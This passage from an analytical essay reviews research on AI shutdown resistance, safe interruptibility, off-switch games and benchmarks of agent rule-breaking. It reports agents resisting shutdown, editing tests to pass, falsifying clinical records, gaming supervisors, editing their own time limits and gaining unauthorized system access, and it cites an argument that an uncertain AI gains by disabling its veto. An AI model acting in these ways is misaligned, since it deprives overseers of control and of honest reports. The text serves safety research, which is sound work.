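A lexicographic objective has no such exchange rate. The program first checks whether a plan leaves its safeguards alone (1) or not (0), and it compares scores only between plans that tie on this check. A plan rated (1, 19) therefore beats one rated (0, 100), and would beat one rated (0, 1,000,000). The cap still has a removal value in points, but no number of points makes up for a lower first entry, so Premise 5 is false for any plan that changes a safeguard.

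Uncertainty can make this kind of agent useless. Suppose the first entry is the probability that the safeguards stay intact, and each hour of running carries a one-in-a-million chance that a bug overwrites the register. The agent would then choose not to run at all, however high it could score. The designers could tell it to treat any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. But it would then accept a plan with a 1-in-11,000 chance of a breach each night, and over 30 years the expected number of breaches would be about one.

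A better remedy is to apply the first check to the program's next action, for example whether it sends a command to write to the register. The program can usually determine this without forecasting. But the check then covers only breaches that the designers can describe as single actions, so it would allow a series of permitted steps that together disable a safeguard.

### Learning algorithms that ignore interference

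An agent that learns by trial and error may place no value on a looser restriction because of how it updates its estimates. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn that going out brings little reward and stay indoors, which the operator did not want. Another robot might learn to disable the shutdown button.

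Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if any bias from past interruptions fades with time, so that the agent ends up acting as if nobody would interrupt it again. They compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of estimates of the reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, both revise the estimate for the last action, using the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next situation. For that next situation, Q-learning uses the estimate for the best available action, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes, even if an operator forced it. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates and leave Q-learning's unchanged.

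In the example from their proof, each reward counts half as much as the one before. One route gives a reward of 1 per step, for a total of 2, and another gives 0.9, for a total of 1.8. If an operator interrupts the agent on the better route at least half the time, that route's total drops below 1.75. Sarsa then learns to take the other route, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning stays on the better route despite the interruptions.

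"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, but Sarsa can be made so by updating it with the action it would have chosen without the interruption. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, so some interruptions have to fail, though less and less often. The paper proves a similar result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. Great intelligence alone therefore doesn't make an agent resist interruption.

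In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to anything that changes an agent's action before it takes effect, including filters and physical damage. They show that an agent's response depends on the equation its algorithm solves in the long run. Evolution strategies, which search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, adapt fully to the interference. Q-learning and "virtual" Sarsa, which resembles the repaired version, settle on the policy that would be best without it. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call "empirical", allows for interference with its later actions but not with its current one.

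They tested this in a small environment where an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, which gives it a reward of −3.

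| Algorithm | Where it works | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it and has to abort | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Would try to exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

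Ignoring interference has a drawback, which appeared in two further tests. In one, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the reverse.

Designers can sometimes get both good results by choosing what the algorithm records. If it records the move the agent chose instead of the random move that replaced it, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the interference depends solely on the situation and the chosen move.

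*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that the interruptions in both papers force an agent to take a particular action, and that neither paper includes a shutdown state. If rewards stop when the agent is switched off, Q-learning learns to avoid shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether designers can easily make policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, safe. Developers usually train language models with such methods, so the guarantee for Q-learning does not carry over to them.

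### A restriction that carries information

The proof that a larger feasible set never lowers the best score assumes that the optimizer knows its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing how much utility its plan would bring her. The robot can carry out the plan at once, which may involve disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or propose the plan and let her decide whether to stop it.

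In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a software assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with 60% probability, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. Alice's veto is worth 8 points by Rob's own objective, which equals the 40% chance that she would dislike the hotel times the average loss of 20 that she prevents. The veto's removal value is −8.

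The second row of the table is also from Neth, and the third extends the pattern. The last column shows how often Alice can give the wrong answer before Rob does better by not asking, assuming she is wrong equally often about good and bad hotels.

| Possible values of the hotel | Book at once | Ask Alice | Gain from asking | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
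| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and that it strictly gains if its plan might be good or bad for that person. As the table shows, the gain vanishes as the robot becomes more certain. A robot with no uncertainty defers only to someone who never errs. They accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

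Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this to object to the whole approach. It argues that an uncertain AI would do better to avoid shutdown, learn everything it can about what people want, and then act on that knowledge than to defer. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, so that asking her in the first example is worth only 16.7. If Rob could disable the veto and learn her tastes perfectly from her past bookings, it could expect 18, so the veto's removal value would be +1.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective.

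The objection matters less if the AI would learn the right objective, because people would then have little reason to switch it off. It matters a great deal if the designers gave the AI wrong assumptions about how behaviour reveals preferences, because the AI would become confident in the wrong objective and stop deferring. According to Arbital, this is the expected result of any starting assumptions that anyone knew how to write down in 2017. Keeping the AI permanently unsure isn't a good remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies defers more but achieves less, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

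The robot may resist even while it is still uncertain. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and the AI may gain by disabling its switch even though the human is perfectly rational. If the rational human sees everything, the AI loses nothing by always deferring. Neth adds that an agent may prefer not to learn if it gives extra weight to the worst case, because evidence can mislead, or if it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly.

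### Stopping at a good enough score

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose the delivery program's objective counts points only up to a target of 60. The 4-hour run earns 64, which counts as 60, and a 10-hour run also counts as 60. The cap no longer excludes anything better, so its removal value is zero and premise 1 is false.

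The removal value depends on the target. With a target of 80, the program still earns 64 with the cap but could reach 80 without it, so the removal value is 16.

Even a modest target also fails to remove the incentive if the program maximizes its chance of reaching it, because any increase in that chance is an improvement. Suppose traffic keeps the score below 60 on 3% of nights with the cap and on 0.1% without it. Removing the cap raises the chance of success from 97% to 99.9%, and a program that maximizes only that chance will remove the cap if the edit carries no penalty.

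The designers could let the program accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of reaching the target. The capped run would qualify, but so would a plan that removes the cap and runs for 10 hours, and the program has no reason to avoid that plan if it finds it first. If the program instead examines plans that leave its settings alone before any others, and stops at the first plan that qualifies, it won't edit the cap while an ordinary plan is good enough. On a night of unusually heavy traffic, every ordinary plan might fall short, and the program would then consider plans that change its settings.

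### No preference between the outcomes

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem, published by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in 2024, about an agent that can make its shutdown button more or less likely to be pressed. Under six assumptions about rational choice, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed, it presses the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. A lexicographic agent that puts deference first violates that assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it.

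Thornley's own solution is an agent that lacks a preference between the two outcomes, which is different from being indifferent. If the program is indifferent between shutting down and finishing a run that scores 64, it prefers a run that scores 65 to shutting down, so it has a reason to protect such a run. If it lacks a preference, a small improvement to one outcome doesn't create one. Similarly, someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in teaching, and still have none after the law firm adds £100 to its offer.

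Thornley's 2025 paper *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Suppose the program scores 64 points a night and runs for one night or two, depending on whether someone presses the button after the first. It can give up 1 point to make the press less likely.

| Choice | Chance of stopping after one night | Score if it stops | Score if it continues |
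|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 64 | 128 |
| Interfere | 10% | 63 | 127 |

An ordinary maximizer interferes because that raises its expected score from 96 to 120.6. Thornley's agent compares 63 with 64 and 127 with 128. Interference gives the lower score at both lengths, so the agent leaves the button alone. It does not rank one-night histories against two-night ones, so V′ − V is undefined for it and premise 2 does not apply. The same design would work for the 4-hour cap if the program compared 4-hour runs only with other 4-hour runs, and 10-hour runs only with other 10-hour runs.

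Thornley, Roman and colleagues reported a first test of the training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They trained simple agents to collect coins in small simulated grids, and reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing the same length of history. The agents learned to vary the length at random and collect coins effectively at each length. This is evidence that training can produce the behaviour in very simple agents, but only weak evidence about capable ones.

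Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. Thornley's program, for example, would not spend even 1 point on a backup battery, because the battery would only stop a power cut from shortening the program's run. The operators can fit the battery themselves, but they would have to foresee each such need. Thorstad accepts that this loss might be acceptable, depending on how common and serious resistance to shutdown turns out to be.

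### Whether training produces the intended objective

All these designs specify what an agent wants or how it chooses, but developers who train a system can check only what it does. If the register reads 4 on every night of training, the fixed-limit program and the register program behave identically, so training cannot favour one over the other. The developers could set the register to 10 on some nights and penalize any run longer than 4 hours, but they would need a similar test for every other difference that might matter later.

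*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalizes this worry. It shows that, under its assumptions, most goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training would lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. One assumption is that the agent meets none of its training states in the new situation. We also can't infer much about which goal training selects by counting goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that we can't infer much about how an agent will behave from what holds for most rearrangements of its values.

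Tests of language models give evidence on both sides. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Developers presumably didn't intend this, but the finding rests on questionnaire answers from models that are now old. In a 2026 experiment that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave models a task that a shutdown script would interrupt. When told to allow the shutdown, Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of trials, o3 in 2% and GPT-5 in none.

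A team at DeepMind then explained to three leading models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, and it counts against the view that training had given these models a strong objective of staying on. The result doesn't show which objective they do have, because a model that defers above all else and one that defers only until the task is worth enough would both comply when little is at stake.

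## Whether AI agents break rules more when the rules cost them more

Researchers have to vary how much following a rule reduces task performance to tell whether a model always defers or defers only when little is at stake. If the rule itself stays the same, an agent that judges violations by its ordinary objective should break it more often as following it reduces performance more, and less often as the penalty or the chance of detection rises. An agent that knew the exact gain and loss from a violation would start breaking the rule every time once the gain exceeded the loss, and would never break it before then. Real agents estimate the gain and loss roughly, so the share of runs with a violation should change more gradually.

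For example, operators could leave the delivery program's cap at 4 hours and vary the number of parcels. On a quiet night, the program might find its best plan in 3 hours and gain nothing by editing the cap. A program that edits its cap out of habit would still do so on quiet nights, while one that puts deference first would leave it alone even on the busiest night.

The delivery program has a real counterpart. In 2024 the company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, had sometimes edited the time limit on an experiment instead of making the experiment faster. The company recommended running the system in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the internet. The edits show that a system built on language models can find a way to relax its own restrictions, but not whether it would do so less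 if the restrictions hindered it less or if relaxing them carried a larger penalty.

### Fines and a more expensive supplier

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested half of the prediction. They had twelve language models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company chat and told them to care about cost and delivery times. A state regulation favours suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest uncertified supplier charges $2,800 for toner cartridges and delivers in two days, while the cheapest certified one charges $5,200 and takes seven. The assistant can buy toner either way, but following the rule means paying $2,400 more, waiting five more days and giving up some quality.

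Some prompts also described a fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, $4,800 with a "possible" one, or $7,200 with a "likely" one. In money alone, breaking the rule saves $2,400 and costs, on average, the fine times the chance of an audit. The $2,400 fine would cancel the saving only if an audit were certain. The $7,200 fine outweighs the saving whenever the chance of an audit is above one in three.

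The clearest difference between the small and large fines fits the prediction. When the prompt worded the rule as a command, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in 34% of runs with the small fine and 100% with the large one. But the small fine reduced compliance compared with no fine. The table shows how often six of the models complied, including under a neutral wording that mentioned only that the state had enacted a regulation.

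| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

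Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Under the command wording, the figure fell by more than 20 points for only three of the twelve models and did not fall for five.

Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of daycare centres, in which a fine for collecting children late led more parents to come late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. The result would also be consistent with the shadow-price account if the assistant expected serious penalties for breaking state law when the prompt mentioned no fine, and lowered that estimate on learning that audits were unlikely and the fine was only $2,400. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also can't show whether the fine or the chance of an audit mattered, because the two rose together.

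Another comparison comes closer to changing only the chance of detection. When the prompt added that a similar company had been fined, compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. The news may also have suggested that the authorities take the rule seriously. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two models.

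Some of the behaviour doesn't fit a cost calculation. When the prompt described a board policy of putting cost first, five models complied in at most 4% of runs, whatever the fine. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the certified supplier is cheaper on average, so an assistant minimizing the company's costs would have complied. These models seem to have treated the policy as an order to buy the cheapest toner.

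The suppliers' prices stayed the same throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a rule becomes more expensive to follow. Urgency may be an exception. When an employee cited a deadline, under the neutral wording with a small fine, no model complied in more than 9% of runs. Okamoto and colleagues treat urgency as a separate weakness, but certified suppliers are slower, so a deadline also increases what an agent gives up by following the rule. A deadline of less than a week would rule out every compliant purchase.

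*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varies the size of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, a game with no rule to break. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The paper compares the standard penalties with penalties a tenth as large and ten times as large. An agent that minimized only its own penalty would behave the same at all three scales, and one with a fixed aversion to betrayal would betray more as the stakes grew. The stakes had little consistent effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but GPT-4o became more selfish as they shrank, which neither kind of agent would do.

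### Targets that honest work can't reach

Most experiments on rule-breaking instead give the agent a target that it can't meet honestly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in healthcare and clinical trials. In each, the agent works from a command line and is given ethical, legal or safety rules, but a performance measure rewards a result that conflicts with them. Each scenario has an "incentivised" version, which describes the desired result and what depends on it, and a "mandated" version, in which the agent is told to ensure that result. Four language models scored every run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation.

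| Model | Violations, incentivised | Violations, mandated | Violations that the same model later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | None to judge |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 14 of 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 19 of 20 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 22 of 23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 14 of 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 23 of 27 |
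| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 19 of 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 26 of 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 25 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 31 of 35 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 46 of 49 |

Across all the models, agents broke rules in about 34% of mandated runs and 29% of incentivised ones, and three models broke them less often in the mandated version. This comparison doesn't test the shadow-price prediction, because the rule, the files and the shortfall are the same in both versions. Only the wording changes, and agents may take a firmer order as permission to break the rule as well as a sign of higher stakes.

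For the last column, Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs as if it were an outside examiner. The models condemned about 83% of the violations, so an inability to recognize misconduct doesn't explain most of them. But judging a finished record is easier than noticing a problem halfway through the work, especially when the model is asked specifically about misconduct.

In the clinical-trial scenario, an agent has a target of 50 invitations a day but may invite only patients whose laboratory result is 10.0 or lower. The database holds 30 eligible patients and 25 whose result is 10.5. In one run, MiniMax M2.7 falsified the records of all 25 ineligible patients.

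How much the rule lowers the best achievable score depends on the agent's objective. If the objective counts invitations, the best score is 30 with the rule and 55 without it, so the removal value is 25. The shadow price is zero, because raising the cut-off from 10.0 to 10.1 would admit nobody. But if the agent is required to reach 50, no plan satisfies both the rule and the target, so V, the removal value and the shadow price are all undefined. Researchers could make V defined again by counting refusal as an option, but it would then equal whatever value the agent's objective assigns to refusing, which they haven't set and can't observe. This kind of test measures whether an agent refuses under pressure, which is worth knowing, but it isn't evidence about how the agent responds to a rule's removal value or shadow price.

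With a small change, the scenario could test the prediction. Suppose the agent can reach 50 honestly by requesting records from other hospitals, and researchers vary how long this takes, from one minute to several hours. They then know how much time the rule adds in every version, and can check whether falsification becomes more common as that time increases.

### Pressure on impossible tasks

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) also used impossible tasks, but they varied both the pressure on the agent and the chance of detection. They registered their main predictions before collecting the data. Each of their 20 programming tasks came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also that the task would be accepted once every test passed. They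 counted an agent as cheating if it changed the tests or made its program pass the contradictory one.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 runs each. Over the same number of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86%, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76%, and the odds were 40% lower with a note that a human auditor would review every change. Both effects were in the predicted direction, but neither remained statistically significant after the planned correction for testing several predictions.

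The unplanned comparisons are more informative, though they need confirmation. Among the three models that cheated, messages about repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. If pressure worked by raising the stakes, the threat should also have had a large effect, unless staying in operation has little influence on these models' behavior. The auditor note lowered GPT-5.6's rate from 97% to 75% but had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. Ozer and Nti later added two models. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the note and 26 of 60 with it, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs. So two of the five models that cheated responded to the chance of detection.

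Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, compared agents under low and high pressure in tasks such as planning trips and using websites. In one case the agent had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning under a ban on air travel, and the fastest train would have arrived five hours late. Under high pressure, the share of constraints that GPT-4o respected fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to reach their goals. But three of their five models broke more constraints under high pressure and also succeeded less often, which could mean that the high-pressure tasks were simply harder.

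Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, present the same results with identical figures, so the two papers count as one experiment. The second paper adds a formal model. Let P be the weight that the agent gives to failing its task, and let s be its penalty for breaking a rule. If following the rule leads to failure with probability f₁ and breaking it with probability f₂, then breaking the rule pays when

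P(f₁ − f₂) > s.

Jiang and colleagues shorten this to P > s, which is correct only if the agent is certain to fail by complying and certain to succeed by violating. Under the full version, if P is 10 and s is 4, the agent breaks the rule when the task is impossible without breaking it. If an honest route succeeds 70% of the time, f₁ is 0.3, so breaking the rule gains at most 3, which is less than s, and the agent complies. The experiment doesn't test this, because it measures neither P nor s. Vlachakis faced a similar problem with the London banks, whose shadow prices depended on a capital limit he had to assume.

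### The same rule in two places

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed where the agent read a rule while keeping constant how much the rule hindered it. They built 97 office tasks in seven fictional organizations. The agent can complete each task only by breaking a rule, such as a requirement for two signatures on a payment, though it can get close while following the rule. In one version the rule is in an internal document, and in the other the user states it. Twelve models attempted each version with and without persistence, meaning instructions to carry on until the task was complete and up to six automatic reminders if they stopped early.

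| Where the agent reads the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Obeying the rule reduces task performance equally in both versions, so that reduction can't explain why, without persistence, the models broke the document's rule about seven times as often. A difference in the penalty for breaking the rule might explain it, if the models' objectives include pleasing the user and ignoring the user's own words displeases the user more. But Lee and colleagues didn't separately measure that penalty, so this explanation only fits the result after the fact.

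Persistence may raise the value of finishing the task, or it may just act as another order. Half of the extra violations came before the first reminder, so the reminders can account for at most half of the increase.

A real incident in July 2026 had a similar background. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Lee and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's report, agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and turned increasingly to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve. Ozer and Nti write that the agents gained access while looking for ways to improve their evaluation scores.

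### Misreading, forgetting and habit

Agents may break rules for reasons unrelated to a rule's shadow price. They may misread their instructions, as when clearer wording ended the resistance to shutdown in DeepMind's tests. Similarly, when Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. This result supports both misreading and the shadow price as explanations, because the sentence resolves an ambiguity but also gives the agent an honest way to succeed, which would remove the gain from cheating.

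The models' reports help to separate these explanations. In 97% of the runs with cheating, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification. An agent that had honestly guessed wrong about which of the two mattered more would have little reason to hide the conflict. Kimi explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, which fits a misunderstanding. GPT-5.6 did so in 19 of 103 and Gemini in none of 120, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

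Agents may also break rules because they lose track of them during long tasks. Jiang and Tang suggest this for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model they tested, which rarely offered excuses for its violations. Losing track explains much less of the rule-breaking in Unfinished-Bench. In 98% of the violations of a document's rule with persistence, the agent had already opened the relevant passage before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down first. Okamoto and colleagues likewise found that the assistant mentioned the regulation in its stated reasons in 96% of violations.

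Habits from training are the hardest explanation to rule out. Training that rewards a model for passing tests could teach it to make tests pass whatever the stakes, which would fit Gemini's 120 violations in 120 runs. Differences between models also point to training. Overall compliance in the purchasing experiment ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models given the same suppliers, wordings and fines. Li and colleagues tested nine older models in their scenarios and found that violations rose from 6% in GPT-5.1 to 21% in GPT-5.5 but fell in five of the nine model families. The rules hindered the task equally for both generations, so the models must have changed in their habits, their objectives or their skill at finding ways around the rules.

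A model's answers about shortcuts are a poor guide to whether it will take them. GPT-5.6 and Kimi each rejected the dishonest option in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas but cheated in most of the programming tasks.

Habit and calculation can also lead an agent to break the same rules, since trial-and-error training strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded before. They differ when following a rule doesn't hinder the agent, because it may still break the rule out of habit but would have no calculated reason to. All of Ozer and Nti's tasks contained a contradictory test, so their results can't show whether Gemini would also cheat on a task it could finish honestly.
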